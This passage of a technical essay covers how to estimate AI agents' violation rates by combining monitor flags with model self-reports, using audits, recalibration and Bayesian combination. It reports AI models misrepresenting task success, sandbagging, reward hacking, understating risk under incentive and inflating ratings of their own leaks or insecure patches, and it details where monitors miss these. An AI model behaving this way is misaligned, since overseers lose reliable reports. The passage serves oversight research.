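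Suppose the company in the example built two such layers, with each passing on only what it flags. A probe flags 95% of bad tasks and 20% of good ones. A reviewer then reads those 2,150 tasks and flags 80% of the bad and 10% of the good. Both layers flag 152 bad tasks and 196 good ones, so the risk after a final flag is 44%, twice that of the original monitor. The reviewer reads only about a fifth of the tasks. But the probe missed ten bad tasks, and improving the reviewer would not recover them.

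McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule for choosing which cases to pass on. They sent the text monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two scores. At a given computing budget, this beat either method alone. Adding a text monitor weaker than the probe still helped, so the two were making different mistakes. Choosing cases near the median made sense because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. With a base rate of 2%, nearly all the tasks in the middle of the ranking are good, and the company would do better to send the monitor those near the top.

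### Missed cases and false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tested how well 22 models work as text monitors by themselves, using 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contained one case of misbehaviour and one benign response to the same or a closely matched request. The share of misbehaviour that a model missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. On the best-fit line through all 22 models, a model that misses 30% of misbehaviour has a false-alarm rate of about 36%. With those rates, the company's monitor would raise 3,528 false alarms along with its 140 correct flags, and the risk after a flag would be under 4%.

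The correlation is only moderate because the models differ in skill as well as in caution. Some were worse than others on both rates. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few that balanced the two well.

Results also varied with the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors caught violations of safety rules and permissions most easily. Requiring them to quote evidence for each flag reduced the number of these violations they missed but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because a response on a dangerous subject always contains something to quote. Monitors often missed sycophancy and bias, and requiring quotations helped little. When a hint has skewed a conclusion, there may be no single sentence to quote as evidence.

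Training a monitor to detect one kind of misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting another. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different sets of examples and tested it on specification gaming in code, where a program exploits a loophole in the task. None of the training sets contained this behaviour. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the two rates.

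| Training data | Missed | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Insecure code | 86% | 6% | 2.3 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 7% | 89% | 1.0 |
| All sets together | 70% | 7% | 4.3 |

After training on insecure code, the model missed none of the insecure code in the test but missed 86% of the gaming. The version trained on sycophantic answers missed very little, but its flags were worthless. The last version missed more than the untrained model, but its flags were nearly three times as informative.

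These are mostly cheap models, many of them well behind the current ones. Hall and Thompson give a better idea of what stronger monitors can do. They used a METR collection of logs of models attempting software and research tasks, in which human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour. They added recent models such as GPT-6 Astra to the monitors METR had tested. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

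Even a monitor that caught all 200 of the company's bad tasks would raise 490 false alarms at that rate, so the risk after a flag would be only 29%. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 also refused to label the logs at all, a failure that neither rate includes. A company that stores a refusal as "no flag" will raise its monitor's miss rate without noticing.

### Are monitors better calibrated than self-reports?

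There is little direct evidence that an outside monitor gives more trustworthy probabilities than the model under suspicion, though people often assume it does. The main test in *AutoMonitor-Bench* collected only verdicts, and a verdict has no calibration until someone attaches a frequency to it. Because their probes were imperfectly calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues avoided treating a probe score of 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty. Jev's stated probabilities were also miscalibrated. The Qwen3.6-27B experiment compared self-reports with outside monitors, but only on AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

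A monitor calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases will overstate the risk in work where bad cases are rarer. If it is perfectly calibrated on that set and gives a risk of 80%, the odds have gone from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. Its evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. In the company's work, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 49, or a risk of 7.5%. The monitor's figure of 80% would be more than ten times too high.

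Self-reports have faults too, including models' tendency to rate themselves as better behaved than other AI agents. The monitor's errors are less likely to depend on what the model stands to gain, so they are easier to measure and correct, provided somebody knows what the model actually did.

### Checking only the flagged tasks

Benchmarks avoid this problem by choosing cases where the truth is fairly clear. For sycophancy, *AutoMonitor-Bench* kept only questions that a model answered correctly without a misleading hint and wrongly with one. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model had exploited the task. McKenzie and colleagues dropped conversations whose stakes were ambiguous. These are reasonable ways to build a test, but they remove the hard cases, so monitors will probably do worse on ordinary work. *AutoMonitor-Bench* describes the lack of fully verifiable truth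 as a central difficulty.

A company that wants to know the rates for its own tasks has to audit some of them, carefully establishing what happened in each. Audits are expensive, and violations are rare. Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, about the base rate in the running example. At that rate, an auditor would read about 50 sessions to find one violation, so a company may be tempted to audit only what the monitor flags.

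Suppose the company audits only the 630 flagged tasks, finds 140 bad ones and treats the rest of the work as good. It concludes that the base rate is 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%, when it is really 2%. The monitor appears to have caught every violation, though it missed 60 of 200. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination.

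The same audits also distort the estimate of the model's admission rate, which is really 40%. The monitor flagged 140 bad tasks and missed 60, so between 20 and 80 of the model's 80 correct admissions could be on flagged tasks. The company would therefore measure an admission rate between 14% and 57%, depending on how often the model admits the same violations that the monitor catches.

Tests on past incidents can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The truth is known in these cases, but an incident is recorded because somebody noticed it, and people can simulate only attacks they have thought of. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which can turn up violations that nobody anticipated.

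### Auditing a random sample of the rest

The remedy is to audit some unflagged tasks as well, chosen at random, and to count each one for all the tasks it represents.

1. Audit all 630 flagged tasks. This finds the 140 bad ones, and each counts once.
2. Draw 500 of the 9,370 unflagged tasks at random and audit them. On average the sample will contain 3.2 bad tasks.
3. Give each task in the sample a weight of 9,370/500, or 18.74, because it stands for about 19 unflagged tasks.
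4. Add up the weights of the bad tasks. If the sample contains three, the estimate is 140 + 3 × 18.74 = 196 bad tasks in all, of which the monitor missed 56.

The estimated base rate is then 1.96% and the monitor's estimated true-positive rate is 140/196, or 71%, both close to the true values. In general, the weight is one divided by the probability that the company audits the task. The same weights work for any other rate, such as the model's admission rate, but only if the company chooses which tasks to audit at random. If auditors pick tasks that look odd, the audit probabilities are unknown, so the company can't calculate the weights.

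The estimate is unbiased, but a single sample can give a number far from the true one, because finding one more or one fewer bad task changes the estimate by 19.

| Bad tasks in the sample of 500 | Estimated number missed | Estimated base rate | Share the monitor appears to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 19 | 1.6% | 88% |
| 3 | 56 | 2.0% | 71% |
| 6 | 112 | 2.5% | 55% |

About 4% of the time, the sample would contain no bad tasks, and the company would be back where it started. If the sample contains three, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) for the risk among unflagged tasks runs from 0.12% to 1.7%, or between 12 and 163 missed bad tasks. The base rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, with the monitor catching 92% of violations, to 3.0%, with the monitor catching 46%.

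The risk after a flag has no such uncertainty, because the company audited every flagged task and found that 22.2% were bad. To use the monitor elsewhere, however, the company needs the likelihood ratio of a flag, which could be anywhere from about 9 to 19 based on these results.

Auditing more tasks improves the estimate slowly. To find about 25 missed violations, the company would have to audit some 3,900 unflagged tasks, and its estimate of how many the monitor missed could still be off by about 30% in either direction. It can do better by concentrating audits on tasks that are more likely to contain violations. It could audit every task where the model admits a violation, which adds at most 178 audits, and sample more heavily from tasks that scored just below the alarm threshold. It must also keep sampling low-scoring tasks. If it audits only 200 of 8,000 such tasks, each violation it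 finds there adds 40 to the estimated total.

Auditors also make mistakes, and false findings distort the estimate most when real violations are rare. Suppose auditors wrongly judge 1% of good tasks to be violations. They would report about five false violations among the 500 unflagged tasks, more than the three real ones, and the estimated number of missed violations would rise from 60 to about 150. It is therefore worth having a second person check every violation found in the random sample.

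This bears on a suggestion by Hall and Thompson, who think AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, even though they cannot be relied on to catch every case. The idea is sound in principle. If a reviewer has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, then

base rate = (share of tasks flagged − f) / (t − f)

With t at 80% and f at 5%, the reviewer would flag 6.5% of the company's tasks, and the formula returns the correct 2%. But if f were 6% and the company still believed it was 5%, the reviewer would flag about 7.5% and the formula would give 3.3%. An error of one point in f would hardly matter for behaviour that occurs in a third of tasks. At a base rate of 2%, however, the company has to know the false-positive rate very precisely, which requires careful audits.

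### Estimating error rates without the truth

Statisticians have long tried to avoid audits altogether. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers several doctors who record different answers about the same patient. Its method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority answer. It then estimates how often each doctor errs if that guess is right, uses those error rates to update the probabilities of each patient's true state, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. This is a latent-class model, which means that each case's class, here good or bad, is hidden and has to be inferred from how the sources agree and disagree.

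A monitor and a self-report alone don't provide enough data to estimate all five unknowns, which are the base rate and two error rates for each source. The data consist of four counts: tasks with both a flag and an admission, with only a flag, with only an admission, and with neither. Since the counts must add up to the total number of tasks, they supply only three independent facts. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations with different base rates. The second population adds three facts and only one unknown, its own base rate, for a total of six facts and six unknowns.

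Suppose the company's work divides equally into routine tasks, 1% of them bad, and difficult tasks, 3% of them bad. The company knows which tasks are difficult but not the two base rates. If the sources err independently, it will see 65 more flags and 39 more admissions among the difficult tasks. Replacing a good task with a bad one adds 0.65 flags and 0.39 admissions on average, so the company can work out the ratio of those two numbers from the increases, but not the numbers themselves. For that, it also needs to count the tasks with both a flag and an admission. We would expect about 16 of these among the routine tasks and 44 among the difficult ones, and only one sensible set of rates fits all the counts.

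The method needs the error rates to be the same in both groups, which is doubtful if difficult tasks also make violations harder to spot. It also needs the sources' errors to be independent among good tasks and among bad tasks. Suppose instead that 50 of the 200 bad tasks involve a violation too subtle for either source to detect. The monitor flags 5% of those tasks and the model admits 1%, the same rates as for good tasks. For the overall rates to stay the same, the monitor must flag about 92% of the other 150 bad tasks and the model must admit 53% of them.

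| | Truth | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 1.5% |
| Monitor flags bad tasks | 70% | 92% |
| Model admits bad tasks | 40% | 53% |

The latent-class model fits these data perfectly, but all three of its estimates are wrong. It identifies the class of tasks that both sources react to, and the 50 subtle violations lie outside that class. If difficult and routine tasks have the same proportion of subtle violations, separating them doesn't help, and neither does collecting more data.

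A third source would make it possible to estimate everything from one population, but only if it failed on different cases from the other two. Three language models reading the same transcript would probably fail on the same cases, especially if they tend to favor the agent. The results of McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a probe is a better candidate.

Even a small random audit can expose the mistake. If the latent-class estimate were right and the monitor had missed only 12 or 13 bad tasks, a random sample of 500 unflagged tasks would contain fewer than one bad task on average, and three or more only about 3% of the time. The company would typically find about three in a sample of that size.

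## When recalibration removes bias without losing information

A company can use audits to measure how often a violation follows each kind of report, so it doesn't have to take the reports at face value. If violations occur in 12% of the audited tasks where a model reported a 5% risk, the company can read every later "5%" as 12%. This is called recalibration, and it doesn't require knowing why the model understates its risk. It also works on a monitor's scores. Recalibration removes some biases completely, but others destroy information that no correction can recover.

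### Why recalibration works

Recalibrated reports are calibrated even when several different original reports are changed to the same new value, say 12%. The event happened in 12% of the tasks with each of those original reports, so it happened in 12% of all those tasks combined.

In Murphy's formula, resolution depends on the event frequencies fₖ and the base rate b, but not on the stated probabilities pₖ. Changing every pₖ to fₖ therefore reduces the calibration error to zero without changing the resolution. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* shows, equivalently, that resolution is the variance of the recalibrated reports.

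If different reports have different frequencies, the company can also work backwards from the recalibrated value to the original report, so it loses no information. If two reports share a frequency, recalibration turns them into the same number. The resolution still doesn't change, but the company can no longer tell which report the model gave. That could matter later, for example if a flag is stronger evidence after one of the reports than after the other, so it makes sense to keep the original reports.

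Bröcker proves a more general version that holds for every strictly proper score, meaning any score on which forecasters expect to do best only by reporting their honest probability. The recalibrated report scores better than any other forecast computed from the original report alone. Bröcker also shows that a coarser version of a report never has more resolution than the report itself.

In the running example, the model's plain admissions and denials give these scores.

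| Stated risk | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% after an admission, 0% after a denial | 0.0055 | 0.0033 | 0.0218 |
| 45% after an admission, 1.2% after a denial | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0163 |

The raw self-reports do worse than a constant forecast of 2%, which scores 0.0196. After recalibration, they do slightly better than the monitor, which scores 0.0169.

Neither the size nor the direction of the bias matters here. A model that denied every violation and reported one in every task without a violation would be a perfect source once the company knew that its reports were always reversed. In a less extreme case, the image classifier in the blood-cell study was right about 94% of the time but underconfident. Recalibration cut its calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing any classifications.

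Recalibration cannot separate tasks that received the same report. In one severity field, models entered "low" for 474 of 478 serious cases. Recalibration could not have fixed this, because whatever number replaces "low" applies to every case marked "low".

### A cost for admitting risk

A motivated report can fall on either side of this line. Suppose a developer trains a model to state its risk and scores it by the Brier rule, but a high stated risk also costs the model something, perhaps because people then reject its work. Let p be the risk the model would state honestly, q the risk it does state, and c the cost for each unit of stated risk. The expected penalty is

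(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + cq

As q rises, this changes at the rate 2(q − p) + c, which is zero when q = p − c/2. The best report is therefore c/2 below the true risk, whatever that risk is. With c = 0.2, the model states 35% when it should state 45%. The company can correct this without knowing c, because its audits will show that violations occur in 45% of the cases where the model states 35%.

Information is lost at the bottom of the scale because a probability can't be negative, so every task with a true risk of 10% or less gets a report of 0%. To see how much is lost, suppose that without the extra penalty, the model from the running example would give calibrated probabilities of 45% for the 178 tasks where it admits a violation, 10% for 500 of the others and 0.75% for the rest.

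| Tasks | Bad tasks | Honest report | Report with c = 0.2 | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 80 | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 9,322 | 70 | 0.75% | 0% | 1.2% |

Recalibration corrects the top row but cannot separate the other two, which have merged, so the company learns only what it could from plain denials. Resolution falls only from 0.0037 to 0.0033, but the practical harm is greater than that small drop suggests. If the company can inspect 500 tasks in addition to the 178, it will find 50 violations using the honest reports. With the shifted reports, it has to pick the 500 at random from 9,822 tasks and will find about six.

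If c were 0.19, the three groups would get reports of about 35.5%, 0.5% and 0%. These reports still differ, so recalibration would recover all the information, even though the bias is almost as large as before. The harm depends on whether the bias gives different risks the same report. Real tasks don't fall into three groups, so even a small c would reduce some different risks to the same report of zero, and when violations are rare, most tasks already have risks near zero.

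The value of c may also vary from task to task without the company knowing. Suppose c is 0.2 in some tasks and zero in others. A task with a report of 30% then has a risk of either 40% or 30%. If the two are equally common among tasks with that report, recalibration gives 35%. This is calibrated, but each estimate is five percentage points too high or too low, a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 in resolution among these tasks. All of this assumes that the shift is fixed, and the problem is harder if the model anticipates the correction.

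### One report with two meanings

The blurring can be much worse when circumstances change what a report means. Suppose the model reports a risk of 5% in 1,000 tasks. Half are ordinary tasks, and 5% of those are bad. The other half are done under pressure, such as a tight deadline, and 35% of those are bad. Overall, 200 of the 1,000 tasks are bad, so recalibration replaces "5%" with 20%.

| Stated risk in these 1,000 tasks | Brier score |
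|---|---|
| 5% for all | 0.1825 |
| 20% for all | 0.1600 |
| 5% for ordinary tasks, 35% under pressure | 0.1375 |

Recalibration removes a calibration error of 0.0225 but leaves an equal amount of avoidable error, because the recalibrated estimate of 20% is 15 points too high for half the tasks and 15 points too low for the other half (0.15² = 0.0225). The company can remove this remaining error by recording whether each task was under pressure and recalibrating the two kinds separately. If it inspects only tasks with an estimated risk above 30%, it would inspect none using the blended estimate. Using the separate estimates, it would inspect 500 tasks that contain 175 violations.

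In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this remaining error the "grouping loss". For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true risk among cases that received the same score. Their example is a calibrated cancer test that assigns 60% to a group of people, where everyone in one subgroup has cancer but only 20% of the others do. A plot of stated against observed frequencies would not reveal this difference. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same measure to language models' confidence in their answers, where errors in different subgroups can also cancel out.

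Nobody can measure the whole grouping loss, since that would require knowing the true risk of every case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that splitting the cases by any recorded feature gives a lower bound on it. Suppose the company doesn't record pressure itself, only whether the task had a written deadline, which was true of 80% of the tasks under pressure and 20% of the ordinary ones. The reports of "5%" then split into 500 tasks with a deadline, 29% of them bad, and 500 without, 11% of them bad. Each rate is nine points from the overall 20%, so the split detects 0.09² = 0.0081 of the 0.0225 grouping loss. Detecting the remaining 0.0144 would require recording a better indicator of pressure.

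A company can test whether a report means the same thing in different contexts by splitting the tasks that received it by deadline, type of work or wording of the question. If the audited frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the meaning depends on the context. The researchers found such differences in standard vision and language models, notably when the data differed from the models' training data. Each split requires separate audits for every context. The 500 ordinary tasks in this example contain only 25 violations, and most real groups would contain far fewer.

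### When models rate their own work

A bias can also depend on what the report is meant to reveal. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated actions that they had or had not taken. The baseline presented the action in a new conversation, as material supplied by the user. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model acted and rated the action in a single reply.

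One set of actions was patches for real software problems, which the models rated for correctness on a ten-point scale. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and the projects' own tests showed whether each patch worked. In other settings, planted comments led models to write insecure code, or a model handling email could leak confidential documents. Another set contained 200 computer tasks written in advance, half of which involved phishing or scam emails.

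In the baseline, the correctness ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when models rated a patch in the same turn and to 0.92 when they rated it in the next turn. The chance of wrongly ranking a random pair of one working and one failing patch rose from 1% to 11% in the first case and 8% in the second. Ratings rose much more for failing patches than for working ones.

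The conversation format alone does not explain the drop. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was still 0.99 when it rated GPT-5 patches that the format presented as Claude's own. Across the models, ratings were inflated mainly when the rater had actually produced the work, and the researchers conclude that models somehow recognize their own output. Telling a model in the baseline format that it had written the code made little difference, and average ratings under different statements of authorship were typically within half a point of each other. Letting models reason more before rating didn't consistently help.

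Some of the shifts were large enough to change a decision. In one setting, the bias made approval of an insecure patch five times as likely. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Only the patch ratings could be checked against the truth, so the drop in AUROC is established for coding mistakes but only likely for broken rules. The effect appeared in every model but not in every setting, and it was weaker and less consistent for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The tasks were short, and stronger models have since replaced those tested. A model that reports after days of work may be either less or more likely to treat that work as something it just produced.

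If every rating had risen by two points, recalibration would have removed the whole effect, except for ratings already near the top of the scale. It can't do so when bad work gains more than good work. Suppose a failing patch is rated 8 and a working patch 7. A strictly increasing correction always turns a higher rating into a higher corrected value, so the failing patch still scores higher. The correction also preserves the order of every other pair, so the AUROC, which depends only on order, stays at 0.89.

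A correction that isn't increasing could in principle raise the AUROC. If patches rated 10 failed more often than patches rated 8, replacing each rating with its observed success rate would reverse their order and improve the ranking. But if higher ratings do mean fewer failures, the replacement keeps the order the same and the AUROC doesn't rise. In either case, a failing patch and a working patch that were both rated 9 get the same corrected score.

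The study also implies that frequencies collected while a model rates other models' work will be wrong for its reports on its own work, so the company has to fit the correction to the model's reports on its own tasks, in the format it will use later. Khullar and colleagues also say that moving the action to a new conversation avoids the problem fairly easily. But the model then sees only what the company copies across, so its answer is closer to an external monitor's score than to a self-report.

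### Fitting the correction with few bad cases

With only two possible reports, such as admission and denial, the company can count the audit results for each. With probabilities from 0% to 100%, most values appear too rarely in the audits to give a reliable frequency. The company therefore has to use evidence from reports of similar probabilities, and the common methods make different assumptions about how to do that.

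Binning sorts reports into ranges and assigns each range the event frequency observed in it. It assumes that the risk is about the same throughout a range. When the risk varies within a range, binning loses resolution, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues show. For example, a range from 0% to 10% would merge the 500 tasks at 10% with the 9,322 at 0.75%, as the penalty for admitting risk did earlier.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report never means a lower risk. It takes the observed frequency of violations for each report, from the lowest report to the highest, and pools any frequency that is lower than the one before it with that earlier one. If equally common reports of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% go with violations in 5%, 12%, 8% and 30% of tasks, the middle two frequencies become 10% each. The method finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Because that curve can otherwise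 take any shape, the method is prone to overfitting small samples, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) warns. Pooling also gives different reports the same risk estimate, so some information about their order can be lost.

Logistic scaling, often called Platt scaling, fits a single smooth curve. In its most useful form it works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

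new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) interprets the two recalibration numbers as a source's constant bias in log-odds and a calibration coefficient. Recalibration removes the bias, then multiplies the distance between the result and the base rate's log-odds by the coefficient, which is below 1 for an overconfident source and above 1 for an underconfident one. The coefficient equals the gap between the source's average log-odds in bad and good cases, divided by the variance of its log-odds within each group. For example, an unbiased monitor with a gap of 2 and a variance of 4 has a coefficient of 0.5. If it gives a risk of 50% where the base rate is 2%, the corrected odds are halfway, on a log scale, between 1 to 1 and 1 to 49, which is 1 to 7, or a risk of 12.5%.

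Kahn's derivation assumes that the log-odds follow bell curves with equal spread in good and bad cases. Logistic scaling can fit badly when the real distortion has another shape, such as the shift of ten percentage points in the earlier example. A logistic curve that correctly turns reports of 35% and 10% into 45% and 20% turns a report of 1% into 4%, when the true risk is 11%.

The beta transform is more flexible because it treats the two ends of the scale separately:

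new log-odds = a × ln(r) − b × ln(1 − r) + c

Here r is the original report. When a = b, the formula reduces to logistic scaling of the log-odds. When a = b = 1 and c = 0, it leaves every report unchanged. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) counts this as an advantage over logistic scaling, since a correction should not spoil reports that are already calibrated. The advantage is only over logistic scaling of the raw probabilities, because the log-odds version can also leave reports unchanged.

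| Method | Assumption | Numbers to fit | Main problem when violations are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | Equal risk within each range | One per range | Ranges with no bad task in the sample get 0% |
| Isotonic regression | Risk never falls as the report rises | As many steps as the data produce | Everything ranked below the lowest bad task gets 0% |
| Logistic scaling | A straight line in log-odds | Two | A few bad tasks determine the correction for all the rest |
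| Beta transform | A smooth curve with separate bends at the two ends | Three | Too few high reports to fix the bend at that end |

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recalibration methods, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It judged each method by how much it improved the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, the best methods on average were logistic scaling on log-odds, the beta transform and a version of logistic scaling with a squared term. Binning often made forecasts worse overall, even where it improved the usual measure of calibration. Logistic scaling applied directly to probabilities also made forecasts worse on one large collection, so it matters which version a software package uses.

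The gains depended on how bad the original forecasts were. Recalibration helped consistently on the image tasks, but on the largest set of table-based tasks, even the best methods only slightly outperformed leaving the forecasts alone. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) found something similar with 21 kinds of classifier. The beta transform improved the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, in 67% of cases. Logistic scaling improved it in only about half, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Strong classifiers often gained nothing or got worse. Part of that loss may come from the study's design, which set aside some of the classifiers' training data for calibration. A company that corrects a finished model's reports doesn't lose training data this way.

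Neither comparison included self-reports or language models. A model with a reason to play down its conduct is probably less well calibrated than a well-built classifier, so I expect the correction to matter more for such a model, but the choice of method then depends mainly on how many violations the audits have found.

*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting (2012)* varied the number of calibration cases from 32 to 8,192. Below about 2,000 cases, logistic scaling beat isotonic regression, which overfitted. For the company, 2,000 randomly chosen tasks would include only about 40 bad ones, so isotonic regression may need a much larger sample to beat logistic scaling.

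Recalibration is less reliable with smaller samples. Suppose the company audits 500 random tasks and sorts them by report into ten bins of 50. In a bin where the true risk is 0.75%, there is a 69% chance of finding no bad tasks and estimating the risk at 0%. Otherwise the estimate is at least 2%, so it is never close to the true risk. Logistic scaling avoids these jumps, but with only about ten bad tasks in the sample, even the overall level of risk is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

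An estimate of exactly 0% is especially harmful when more evidence is still to come, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so a later flag could not raise the risk. Kahn avoids this by setting a floor of 0.01% under each source's probability, but that floor is too low here. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 14 would raise 0.01% to only 0.14%, whereas it should raise a risk of 0.75% to nearly 10%. Adding imaginary tasks to each bin at the base rate works better. For example, adding 50 tasks, one of them bad, to a bin of 50 tasks with none bad gives an estimate of 1%.

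If the company audits flagged tasks more often than others, the fit has to use the audit weights, or it will greatly overstate the risk. All four methods can take weights. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023), for example, includes them in its definition of isotonic regression. Logistic scaling on log-odds or a handful of wide bins is reasonable with a few dozen bad tasks. The more flexible methods are reasonable once the audits have found several hundred bad tasks.

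### Trading calibration for spread

Recalibrated probabilities often lie close to the base rate, which can make them seem too moderate to act on. In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, Guthrie and Franck (2024) propose a way to increase their spread, which they call boldness and define as the standard deviation of the predictions. Like logistic scaling, their method adjusts predictions using a straight line in log-odds. To calculate the probability that a set of predictions is calibrated, it uses the outcomes to compare the hypothesis that the predictions need no correction with the hypothesis that they do. The user sets a minimum for that probability, and the method finds the widest spread that meets it.

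They tried it on forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight for 868 ice hockey games. The home team won 53% of them. For comparison, they made up a forecaster who chose probabilities at random.

| | FiveThirtyEight | Random forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original range | 26% to 78% | 26% to 77% |
| Best-fitting recalibration | 18% to 84% | 51% to 56% |
| Widest spread with a 95% probability of calibration | 10% to 91% | 43% to 64% |
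| AUROC throughout | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The AUROC did not change in either column, because the correction is strictly increasing. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score improved only from 0.236 to 0.233, measured on the same games that the researchers used for the fit. Ordinary recalibration moved the random forecaster's predictions almost to the base rate, as it should, but the bolder version let them range over 21 points even though they contained no information about the games.

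In Guthrie and Franck's simulations, the extra spread shrinks as the sample grows. Some of it is therefore allowed only because there is too little data to rule it out, and the method would allow a lot of it for a company with ten audited violations. Stretched probabilities would also overstate the evidence when the company combines them with another source. If the company wants to inspect more tasks, it can lower its inspection threshold, which selects the same tasks as stretching the probabilities would, without making the estimates less accurate.

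## Rules for combining the two sources

After recalibration, a flag means a risk of 22.2% and an admission means a risk of 44.9%. To estimate the risk when a task has both, or when the monitor flags a task and the model denies wrongdoing, the company needs a rule for combining the two sources.

### The four cases

Bayes' rule in odds form handles a second piece of evidence in the same way as the first:

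odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the monitor's result × likelihood ratio of the model's answer

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the sources err independently. Among bad tasks, the monitor must be equally likely to flag those the model admits and those it denies, and the same must hold among good tasks. If so, a flag and an admission together multiply odds of 1 to 49 by 14 × 40, giving 560 to 49, or a risk of 92%.

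| Monitor and model | Bad tasks | Good tasks | Combined likelihood ratio | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, admission | 56 | 5 | 560 | 92% |
| Flag, denial | 84 | 485 | 8.5 | 14.8% |
| No flag, admission | 24 | 93 | 12.6 | 20.5% |
| No flag, denial (silent case) | 36 | 9,217 | 0.19 | 0.39% |

A denial lowers the risk of a flagged task only from 22.2% to 14.8%, so it does not justify ignoring the flag. An admission without a flag deserves about as much attention as a flag did when the company had only the monitor.

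Combining the two sources raises resolution to 0.0065, from 0.0027 for the monitor alone and 0.0033 for the self-report alone. The Brier score falls to 0.0131, about a third lower than that of a constant forecast. Three quarters of that improvement comes from the 61 tasks with both a flag and an admission.

How much it helps to combine the sources depends on how many tasks the company can inspect. With time for 100 inspections, it would find about 22 violations by following the monitor, 45 by following the self-report and 64 by using both. With time for 630, it would find 140 using the monitor alone and only about 147 using both. Most of the 630 inspections would go to tasks that the monitor flagged and where the model denied a violation, and the company would also have inspected these using the monitor alone.

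### Why averaging falls short

A simpler rule is to average the two recalibrated figures. For a task with both a flag and an admission, the average of 22.2% and 44.9% is 34%, but the actual risk is 92%. An average can never exceed the higher of its two inputs, even when the second source gives a new reason for concern. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of several forecasters who each put an event at 90% based on different evidence. Their combined evidence should support a figure somewhat above 90%, but the average stays at 90%.

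Averaging still does better than using either source alone. In the running example, the average has a Brier score of 0.0153, compared with 0.0163 for the self-report and 0.0169 for the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues also found that averaging the scores from their probe and text monitor did better than using either one. Because averaging helps, it is easy to overlook how much better another rule could do.

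Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts, with positive weight on each, is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate. Satopää and Ungar explain this through variance. The more information a calibrated forecast uses, the more it varies from case to case. A combination that used all the information in both forecasts would therefore vary at least as much as the more variable of the two, but an average can't vary more than that one does. In the running example, the monitor's forecast has a variance of 0.0027 and the self-report's has 0.0033. The average of the two forecasts has a variance of 0.0018, while the correct combination has 0.0065.

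The usual correction is to make the average more extreme, which should generally mean moving it away from the base rate. Satopää and Ungar describe a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, it should probably be raised, but moving it towards the nearer end of the scale would lower it. Similarly, for a flag with a denial, the average is 11.7% and the true risk is 14.8%. The theorem is about the forecasts as a whole, however, so moving the average away from the base rate can be wrong in a single case. For an admission without a flag, the average is 22.8%, slightly above the true risk of 20.5%.

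Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the average through a curve:

risk = B(w × monitor's estimate + (1 − w) × self-report's estimate)

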